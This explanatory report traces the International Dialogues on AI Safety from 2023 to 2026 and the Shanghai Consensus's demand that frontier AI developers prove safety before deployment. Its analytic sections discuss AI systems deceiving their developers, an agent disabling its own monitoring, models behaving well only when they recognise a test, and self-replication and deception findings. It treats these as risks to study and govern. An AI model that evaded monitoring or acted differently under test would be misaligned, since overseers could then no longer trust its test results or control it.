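# The 2025 Shanghai Consensus and its demand that AI developers show safety before deployment

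## The dialogues and their first three statements, 2023–2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which scientists and governance experts from China and the West discuss the gravest risks of artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. In its statement, also called the Shanghai Consensus, the participants asked governments to require safety assurance from frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. Safety assurance is evidence and argument, for an authority to examine, that a system's risks stay within agreed limits. Developers would have to provide it before deployment, which means making the system available to anyone outside the company.

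Under such a rule, the developer has to show that a system is safe enough, and the regulator does not first have to show that it is dangerous. The idea was already in the first IDAIS statement, from October 2023. The participants restated it twice in 2024, each time with more detail about what a developer would have to produce.

### Who meets, and why the signatures matter

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. By June 2026 the series was at its fifth meeting, in London, and all four founders were still taking part, according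 to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

A small non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, runs the meetings. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, writes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that the forum's co-founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had worked with it on the Ditchley Park dialogue. The forum began in 2023 as a project hosted by FAR.AI, which announced the forum's full independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum works with different partners in different places, including the Beijing Academy of AI for the second meeting and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, for the third.

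None of the statements is binding. The dialogues are what diplomats call "track II" diplomacy, in which people who do not speak for their governments work out ideas that officials may later take up in formal talks, known as "track I". Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, argued that such meetings are a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and drew on earlier track II diplomacy to advise organisers. The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He is not a neutral source, since he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

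A government considering a burdensome safety rule has to reckon with the objection that its rivals will not follow it. A joint text with Chinese and Western signatories cannot remove that objection, because neither side's government has signed it, but it makes the rule harder to dismiss as a Western device for slowing China down, or the reverse. Some signatories also came from companies that the rule would constrain. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance among the signatories of the Beijing statement, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic among those of the Venice statement.

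The statements may well have influenced officials, but how much is harder to establish, because the evidence comes largely from the people who organise and attend the meetings. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's report of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". Six months later, in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for policy and regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, lists the first two statements among the texts that "have informed" official negotiations. It cites a paper whose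 first-named author, Saad Siddiqui, is a policy researcher at the Safe AI Forum, so this evidence may not be independent either.

### What the burden of proof decides

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the fullest argument for placing it on AI developers in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* between the Beijing and Venice meetings. They rejected the assumption that powerful new systems are "safe unless proven unsafe" and pointed to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies themselves make the case that their products are safe.

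Whether a regulator must prove danger or a manufacturer must prove safety affects the decision only when the evidence is unclear. For example, trials of a new heart pump might neither establish that it is safe enough nor reveal a definite fault. The pump would then go on sale if the regulator had to prove danger, but stay off the market if the manufacturer had to prove safety.

There are many doubtful cases in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues explained that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. It may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues also doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to find such problems themselves, while developers already know their systems in depth.

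They also argued that because people disagree widely about how capable AI will become, a rule that suits only one forecast will not win broad political support. A duty to demonstrate safety adjusts automatically to AI's capabilities, since it is easier to show that a weak system is harmless than that a strong one is. If progress stalls, the duty places little burden on developers. Governments would set the limits of acceptable risk, hire experts and outside auditors to examine the developer's argument, run their own tests, and hold the developer liable if its safety claims later proved false.

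The adjustment creates a problem for the most capable systems. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues conceded that large models could so far be tested only through trial and error, and that nobody knew whether research would solve the underlying problems in time. If there is no way to demonstrate that a very capable system is safe, a strict burden of proof amounts to a ban until somebody finds one. Russell had accepted this at the first dialogue, where he said of developers who cannot demonstrate safety that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

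Whether this is a defect of the rule or its purpose depends on how one weighs holding back a harmless system against releasing one that causes an irreversible catastrophe. The *Science* paper treated the second mistake as far worse. Brian Tse, chief executive of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued similarly at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 that high uncertainty and high stakes call for the precautionary principle. At Ditchley Park, in Beijing and in *Science*, the scientists also tried to make the burden of proof possible to meet by calling on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

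### Three versions of the same demand

The English and Chinese texts of the first statement appear in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The second statement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), and the third is its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024). All three use the term "red line" for a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show.

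| Statement | What developers are to show | To whom | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Their systems will not cross red lines (the text lists none) | Regulators | During training and before deployment | Left open |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Nothing will cross the red lines (the text lists five) | Left open | Left open | For example rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs |
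| Venice, September 2024 | Their systems will not cross red lines such as Beijing's | National authorities, with independent audits | Before deployment, with monitoring afterwards | Above a threshold, a high-confidence safety case |

The Ditchley Park text is the shortest on this point and in some ways the strictest. Its 19 signatories wrote that developers of the most advanced models should "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese version is firmer, because in translation developers must prove this to regulators to obtain their approval, which amounts to a licence requirement. The English version does not specify what a regulator may do if a developer fails to convince it.

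The signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate safety during training, when their own staff may already be using the system. A duty that begins only at deployment would miss that period. They also proposed compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent third-party audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, along with every copy of it, though they did not settle what the red lines were.

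That was the work of the Beijing meeting. On IDAIS's list, no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
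- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other four lines.

These prohibitions call for different kinds of proof. The lines on copying and cyberattack concern what a system is *able* to do, so a developer would have to show that the system lacks an ability, which testing does badly. The line on power concerns what a system does, so the developer would need evidence about its tendencies across situations that no tester has tried. The fifth line, on deception, affects the other four because good results on their tests mean very little if a system can consistently mislead the people who examine it.

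Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" still had no measurable definition, and the signatories called for methods to make the lines testable before any system came near them. They wrote that the "onus should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate" that the lines will not be crossed. Their examples of a convincing demonstration range from careful experiments to mathematical proof, so a developer could meet the loosest of these standards without coming close to the strictest.

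The *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues followed in May, as political and business leaders gathered for the Seoul summit. It had 25 authors, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). Six of them had signed the Ditchley Park text, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had signed the Beijing one. The paper added to the two statements by giving a form for demonstrating safety, the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tsinghua's school of public policy reprinted the paper with a Chinese translation, so Chinese policy readers had the argument in their own language more than a year before the Shanghai meeting. One of the translation's two passages on the burden of proof uses the ordinary Chinese legal term for it.

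In Venice the participants adopted the safety case and, for the first time, made the burden of showing safety depend on a model's capabilities. Scientists and states would first agree on the red lines. They would then set early-warning thresholds below those lines, at levels of capability where a model may cross a line or come close to it. As an invented example, the threshold for the red line on cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a practice network with some human help, well short of carrying out a damaging attack alone. Developers would test their models regularly for such capabilities. Before deployment, outside auditors with access to a developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims.

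A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before further training or deployment. The signatories wanted a safety case for these models because testing yields only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety. They also wanted checks after release, because AI systems that interact with each other and with many users may create unforeseen risks. Automatic checks could verify that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and safely shut the model down if someone runs it outside the conditions the case covers.

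The scheme spares developers of modest systems a heavy procedure. Its weak point is that it relies on tests to determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, the model gets the lighter treatment, so a failure to find danger again counts in the developer's favour, much as it would under the old rule. The remedy in the *Science* paper is a large safety margin, which here would mean a threshold far below the red line. The Venice participants did not specify how far below.

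They were also more cautious about approval than the Ditchley Park signatories had been. Developers "must" demonstrate that their systems will respect the red lines, and states "should" mandate tests and audits, but the IDAIS text uses only "could" for requiring expert approval before a model above the threshold goes any further, the power needed to enforce the rest. The standard of proof also differs between two versions of the text. In the one Gardels printed, a safety case has to demonstrate "a low probability of harm" in a transparent and explainable way. In the other, it is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The first version limits the risk itself, though without giving a number, while the second depends on agreement among scientists, who disagree a good deal about how dangerous these systems are.

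## The Shanghai statement of July 2025 and what it asks of developers

The fourth dialogue ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, and the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, opened there the next day. The Safe AI Forum held the meeting with two Chinese partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao. Hinton attended in person, apparently on his first trip to China. Bengio took part remotely, according to Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The participants discussed deception by AI systems and the risk of loss of control, in which no one can direct or stop those systems.

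The Shanghai Consensus calls on governments to require safety assurance from frontier developers, and on the international community to agree on red lines that can be verified across borders. It also calls for more investment in systems that are safe by design, where developers build safety in from the start.

### Evidence of deception in existing systems

The three earlier statements dealt mostly with future dangers. In Shanghai the participants wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, cites this sentence as a sign of greater urgency in a statement that otherwise largely repeats the earlier ones. Concordia's chief executive signed the statement, so this is an insider's reading, but the Beijing text supports it. In Beijing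 the signatories were still asking for ways to test the red lines before any system came near them.

A system has the capability to undermine control if it can, for example, switch off the program that records its actions. It has the propensity if it tends to do so without anyone telling it to. According to IDAIS, the signatories backed their claim with several examples and case studies. Such cases are good evidence of capability, since a system that has done something once is able to do it, but weaker evidence of propensity, because researchers who study deception often build situations that invite it. A system that deceives its developers in one contrived test out of ten might do so in one ordinary task out of a million, or never.

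If developers bear the burden of proof, as the signatories wanted, they have to explain why behaviour seen even in a contrived case will not occur in real use.

According to Gu, evidence that existing systems had deceived their developers also led the signatories to conclude that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control, or that criminals might use them, with catastrophic results. This extrapolation assumes that the tendency to deceive will persist as systems become more capable, and that developers will not learn to remove it in time. Case studies of present systems cannot establish either assumption.

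The Beijing statement's red lines already included self-copying, power-seeking and deception. In Shanghai, the participants made these dangers central and described some of them as already present. Gu describes the Beijing statement as being about defining risks and preventing misuse, and the Shanghai statement as being about alignment (making a system's aims match human intentions) and control, but this contrast is too sharp.

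### Who signed

IDAIS lists 32 signatories, eight of whom work for the three organisations that held the meeting. The four founders of the series, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, signed, as did Hinton. The list includes two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory but not its director, Zhou Bowen, who attended the meeting.

Few of the signatories come from the companies that the rule would bind. Two who do are Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who had also signed in Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, advises the American developer xAI. No signatory has a stated post at OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Nobody signed from Zhipu AI or ByteDance either, although senior people from both had signed in Beijing. The list is evidence that some people who build frontier systems accept the demand, but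 not that their companies do, because an employee's signature does not commit the employer.

Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that evaluates AI systems, advises on policy and helps to write standards. Their signatures link the statement more closely to the Chinese state than the university scientists' signatures do, though they do not make it government policy. CAICT and an industry alliance in which both hold posts also run voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by the time of the conference. The companies' promises include setting up safety teams and testing their models. Concordia AI found the published descriptions of how they do this fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. The Shanghai demand goes further than these commitments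 because it would oblige developers to show their test results.

After the technical discussions the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

### From the first tests to daily use

In IDAIS's summary, the call for safety assurance would require developers to carry out rigorous safety evaluations and red-teaming before release. An evaluation typically measures a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks, for example by counting how many of 100 practice networks it can break into, so that reviewers can compare models. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. They change their approach as they learn, and may find a failure that nobody had thought to include in the fixed set.

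Developers would also have to monitor their systems before and after deployment. Monitoring before deployment would cover systems in training or in use by the developer's own staff, so it would partly overlap with the Ditchley Park demand that developers demonstrate safety during training.

NetEase's *WAIC 2025* (2025), a post that a trade publication uploaded to the Chinese platform, adds more detail. According to the post, frontier models would have to pass safety evaluations that include third-party assessments, people would have to be able to switch the models off at any time, and developers would have to disclose risks. IDAIS's summary mentions none of these requirements, and a user-uploaded post is a weaker source, but the requirements do fit the Ditchley Park demands for audits and shutdown.

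Each of these measures addresses a different weakness. A developer chooses its own tests and profits from release, so it has a reason to leave out difficult ones, and outside assessors can check whether it did. Disclosure lets an authority act on a risk that the developer would rather not reveal. An off switch limits the damage if everyone has misjudged the system, provided that monitoring reveals the problem in time. The switch does little once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because other people can then run copies on their own computers.

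The red lines would determine what developers have to demonstrate. The Shanghai participants asked for limits on behaviour, meaning actions that AI must never take, whereas Beijing's list had also covered abilities. They also asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The NetEase post describes a permanent global oversight body, which sounds stronger than the one in IDAIS's summary. Rival states would have to cooperate to create either. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Hinton argued at the time that they could, because they share an interest in preventing AI from replacing humans despite their other differences.

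A limit on behaviour cannot be verified without a test. In the same week, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, strategic deception and self-replication. An accompanying technical report evaluated 18 models against them. The framework is separate from the Shanghai statement, but it illustrates the work needed to turn a general prohibition into something testers can measure.

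Research on safe design might give developers a way to meet the burden of proof where testing falls short. The Shanghai AI Laboratory presented one such project at the conference, which applies formal verification to code that AI agents write. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof could show that a particular program is correct, but it would not show what the agent will do next.

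### How a safety case works

Test results, red-teaming reports and monitoring records need an explanation of why they justify releasing a particular system for a particular use. A safety case, which the participants had adopted in Venice, sets out that explanation so that a reviewer can examine it step by step.

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that maintains a company's servers. A monitoring program records everything the agent does, and the developer worries that the agent might disable it. The safety case begins with a claim specific enough to be shown false, such as that the agent will disable its monitoring in fewer than one in a million routine maintenance tasks. "The agent is safe" would be too vague, because it specifies neither the use nor the amount of risk.

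An argument then connects the claim to the evidence. The developer might argue that the agent is unable to disable the monitoring, that other safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it has no tendency to try. Evidence for one of these arguments may be useless for another. If the agent never touches the monitoring in ordinary tests, that is some evidence that it has no tendency to try, but very little evidence that it would fail if it did. To find out whether it could succeed, testers have to instruct the agent to disable the monitoring and help it as much as they can.

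The case also depends on assumptions, which the developer should write down. In this example, the developer might assume that the test tasks resemble real ones, that customers will not give the agent wider access, that nobody will retrain it after the review, and that the developer would notice if the monitoring stopped. Monitoring after release is partly a way to check these assumptions. If a customer gives the agent an administrator's password, the original case no longer covers that customer's use, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

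The reviewer's job is to look for the weakest step. A developer naturally selects evidence that favours its product, so the reviewer should be able to repeat tests, ask for results the developer left out, and question the staff who ran them.

### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose the developer gives the agent 3,000 maintenance tasks and it never disables the monitoring. This is far from enough evidence to support the claim, though it looks like a strong result.

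Let p be the agent's true failure rate, the share of tasks in which it would disable the monitoring. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and it is smaller for higher rates. After 3,000 clean tests, a statistician can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but not rates of 0.1% or lower. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

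| True failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Chance of 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 74% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 99.7% | 5% |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 3,000 of the developer's tests about three times out of four, although its failure rate is a hundred times the claimed maximum. A perfect agent would also pass them all, so the developer cannot determine from a clean record which of the two it has.

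If a system has no failures in n tests, the highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The developer therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure to bring that rate down to one in a million. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million, with no further failures.

Running millions of tests is more practical for software than for heart pumps. If each task takes a minute, one copy of the agent would need almost six years for 3 million tasks, but a thousand copies could finish in 50 hours. Inventing 3 million meaningfully different tasks is much harder. A developer could get 3,000 tests by writing 100 tasks and rewording each of them 30 times. But if the agent always handles the 30 versions of a task alike, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and a failure rate of about 3% remains possible.

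### When a system behaves differently under test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues had warned in *Science* that a model might not, and the Shanghai participants' evidence of deception makes the assumption harder to accept. An agent that always recognises tests and always behaves well in them will pass 3 million as easily as 3,000, so its clean record puts no limit on how often it fails in real use.

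Test results are also much weaker evidence if the agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose it recognises a share r of them and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the rest as it would at work. Only the unrecognised tests can reveal a failure, so after n tests without one, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(n(1 − r)). With 3,000 clean tests, an agent that recognises 90% of them could fail in up to about 1% of real tasks. If it recognises 99%, it could fail in up to about 10%. The developer could correct for this if it knew r, but an agent that hides its behaviour may also hide whether it has recognised a test.

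More tests of the same kind will not fix the safety case, so the developer needs evidence that depends less on the agent's good behaviour. One option is to rely on safeguards, such as running the monitoring program on a separate computer that the agent cannot access. A red team would then attack that setup as hard as it can, using the agent itself where that helps. The agent's intentions matter less because the testers assume from the start that it will try to disable the monitoring.

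This can also reduce the number of tests. If the agent tries to disable its monitoring in at most 1% of tasks, and the safeguard fails against at most one attempt in 10,000, the overall rate is at most one in a million. Supporting the safeguard figure takes about 30,000 attacks without a success, instead of 3 million clean tasks. The reduction depends on the 1% figure, though, which again comes from watching how the agent behaves. A cautious reviewer would assume that the agent tries every time, and would again require 3 million tests. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, which they are not, because a capable agent would look for the safeguard's weakest point and keep using it.

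In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests further kinds of evidence: tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, mathematical proofs about code that a model has written, and tests that third parties can replicate. Replicable tests mainly guard against a developer reporting only its best results, since an agent might recognise a third party's test as easily as the developer's own. Tamper-evident records are more useful against an agent that behaves well only when tested, because they cover its real work.

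Records of real work accumulate only after release. A developer could begin with a few customers and expand as the system completes more tasks without a failure. The first 3,000 real tasks without one would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for similar work, if any failure would have been recorded. This gradual release is reasonable when a company can repair the damage from a failure. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs convincing evidence before the first real task, and most of it would have to come from the system's design and safeguards.

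## First reactions and objections, July 2025 to spring 2026

The Shanghai statement drew little direct response. No public reply from a frontier developer or a government is known, and the fullest early comment came from Concordia AI, whose chief executive had signed the statement. Concordia AI noted the more urgent tone and read the meeting as a sign that leading Chinese and international experts increasingly agree about the severity of extreme AI risks. The participants' agreement is weak evidence about what other experts think, because people who accept an invitation to a dialogue on AI safety probably take those risks seriously already.

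The scientists presented the statement privately to Chinese officials and technology executives, but IDAIS does not name them or report their responses. The organisers did report enthusiasm after the earlier Beijing meeting.

Hinton had two other meetings with officials around that time. He, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. He also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Chen said that Shanghai was coordinating development with safety, and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Neither remark comes close to endorsing a duty on developers. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries leave out which safety risks were discussed.

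On 26 July, the day after the dialogue ended, the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for systems to test AI for risks, and for shared platforms whose safety tests several countries would recognise. These proposals are in line with the Shanghai statement, but the plan is unlikely to be a reaction to it, because drafting a 13-point international plan would probably take more than one night. The plan lacks the central government's name and an official body to carry it out.

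### What companies had already promised

Many of the companies that the rule would bind had already made voluntary promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

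This resembles the Shanghai demand, but the company sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. It has to explain whether and how outsiders take part in that judgement. Its promise to stop applies only if it concludes that it cannot keep the risk low enough, so it can release a model after inconclusive tests without clearly breaking that promise.

The companies' own policies work in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three of them by an independent evaluator, found that all three set conditions for halting deployment, while the companies intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had such a policy, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The policies state intentions, so this count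 does not show how many developers have acted on them.

The Chinese commitments, set out in the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), are looser still. The framework comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Companies promise to red-team their models before each release or update, set their own baselines for acceptable risk, and tell the public about their models' limitations. No authority judges the evidence, and a company that has no evidence of safety faces no penalty. Such a company has not promised to hold its model back, whereas the Seoul signatories have promised to do so in some circumstances.

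The testing promise also differs in emphasis from the Shanghai statement. For large models, it gives priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as education, medicine and finance. A model could do well in all of these and still be able to disable the program that monitors it. A separate promise covers misuse in high-risk settings but does not define those settings. CAICT, which leads the scheme, has said it will promote the commitments through disclosure and test verification. That could grow into outside review, but CAICT would need the power to reject a company's evidence.

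The first version of the commitments, from December 2024, had 17 signatories. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined by July 2025, bringing the total to 22. These five companies are known mainly for phones, network equipment and computer security, so they added little coverage of frontier models. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, still takes part. Concordia AI describes the newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both accounts could be right if the organisers carried over the old list.

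According to an autumn 2025 article in AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The article does not cover anything the companies have published since.

### A Chinese attempt to measure the red lines

The risk management framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI goes further than the company commitments. Besides cyberattacks, strategic deception and self-replication, it covers biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and collusion between systems. It also sets "yellow lines" below the red lines as early-warning indicators.

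None of the 18 Chinese and foreign models in the technical report crossed a red line. Some models built for step-by-step reasoning crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The burden of proof matters in doubtful cases like that last result. Regulators cannot act on it if they have to prove danger, whereas developers who have to demonstrate safety would need to find better evidence or accept the stricter treatment that begins at the yellow line.

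According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers also reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's work as moving closer to British and American practice. Shared software makes it easier for one country to repeat another's tests. But the laboratory is not a regulator, and the models' developers did not have to respond to its findings.

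### Whether developers can meet the burden, and who would check

Most of the objections come from general debates about AI regulation. The most basic is that nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable system is safe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements but not the Shanghai one, said in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him. Testing is also becoming harder. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, warns that models increasingly detect when someone is studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

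Zeng meant this as a warning about superintelligence, but a developer could use it to argue that the rule demands the impossible. Supporters can reply that the rule need not demand certainty. Regulators can set a limit on acceptable risk, such as one failure in a million tasks, and can reserve the full procedure for models above a threshold, as the Venice participants proposed. This is a good answer for an AI agent with a narrow job, but it does not help with superintelligence, where the rule would amount to the kind of ban Russell had accepted at the first dialogue.

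A second worry is that developers would write a favourable case for themselves. In September 2026, the civil-society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complained in their *Statement on RSI 2026* that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The groups want an independent authority to make developers show that their most capable systems, including those used only by their own staff, meet safety requirements.

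To address biased evidence, they propose letting auditors, instead of companies, decide what to test and publish the findings. The choice of what to test matters because even an honestly run test can mislead if it covers the wrong thing, as a test limited to ordinary maintenance tasks would in the server example.

Regulators would need staff who can follow a developer's safety argument. The ITU warns policymakers that industry tests often look for dangerous capabilities, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable. An official who misses the distinction might accept a list of failed attacks as a safety case. AI Frontiers found that China's CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, although some of its member institutions do evaluate models.

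Placing the burden on developers partly answers this objection, as Bengio and colleagues had argued in *Science*. But a regulator that cannot recognise a weak argument will approve dangerous systems under either rule. So the developer's duty reduces how much expertise a government needs, but makes it more important that its few experts are good.

### Cost, rivalry and open weights

A safety case costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If it cost $5 million, a hypothetical figure, that would be 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Large companies might therefore welcome a rule that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

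Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, makes a related charge about countries, arguing that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy, used to protect chosen firms and control access to markets. Her example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected institutions in April 2026. She thinks access to such models depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. She offers no figures, and she writes from a country whose companies compete with Anthropic. But her worry holds whatever the motives were in the Mythos case, because a government that can keep a product off the market on safety grounds can also use that power for other reasons.

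Dong supports replicable third-party safety tests and wants developers to use cryptography to prove facts about a model without exposing its weights or data. Public tests would also help small companies, which would not have to invent their own. The mutual recognition in China's action plan would let them use one set of results in several countries. Capability thresholds would exempt firms that build modest systems but not a small firm with a very capable model. That seems reasonable, because the harm a model can cause does not depend on its maker's revenue.

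Rivalry between states raises a harder problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, six months before the Shanghai meeting, the Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI, told the Shanghai conference that faster deployment could bring a country or company a temporary strategic advantage but weaken human oversight. Both were arguing for caution, but if the advantage is real, a government that makes its own developers wait gives up some of it.

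The Venice statement already contained one reply, the IDAIS signatories' suggestion that market access be conditional on meeting global safety standards. A country could then hold foreign developers to the same rule as its own, so that its companies would not lose customers at home to less careful rivals. This would work best for a large market that foreign companies would be unwilling to leave. It would not affect systems that a rival government uses for its own military, or that a rival company uses to speed up its own research. For those, each side would need a way to check the other. Dong points to the Cold War, when states relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. She concedes that AI is harder to verify, since models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently under test.

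Open weights weaken the market reply further, because anyone can download a published model from abroad regardless of import rules. The developer in the server example could assume that nobody would retrain the agent after the review, but a developer that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will, and that users will remove any safeguard they can. Its safety case would therefore need to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that no likely modification would bring it out.

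The Chinese commitments commit companies only to "appropriate" safety measures when they release a model openly. A stricter approach is to leave dangerous material, such as detailed knowledge about pathogens, out of the training data. The signatories of the 2026 IDAIS statement recommended more research on this approach but doubted that it would last as a solution on its own. Since nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, the difficulty of safeguarding open models is a reason to demand evidence of safety before release.

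### The Red Lines call and the London statement

Two months after the Shanghai meeting, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The call resembles the Shanghai request for international red lines, but it was not necessarily a response to it. About three months before the deadline, the civil-society groups behind the September 2026 statement were still urging governments to open negotiations on international thresholds.

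The next IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Bengio told Transformer that efforts to reduce risk were lagging, and cited the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in cyberattacks in late 2025. The participants put cyberattacks first and biological misuse second. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang heads, published their full statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

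The signatories predicted that terrorists, criminals and even individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts in biology to outperforming them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. They mentioned loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, near the end, among future risks.

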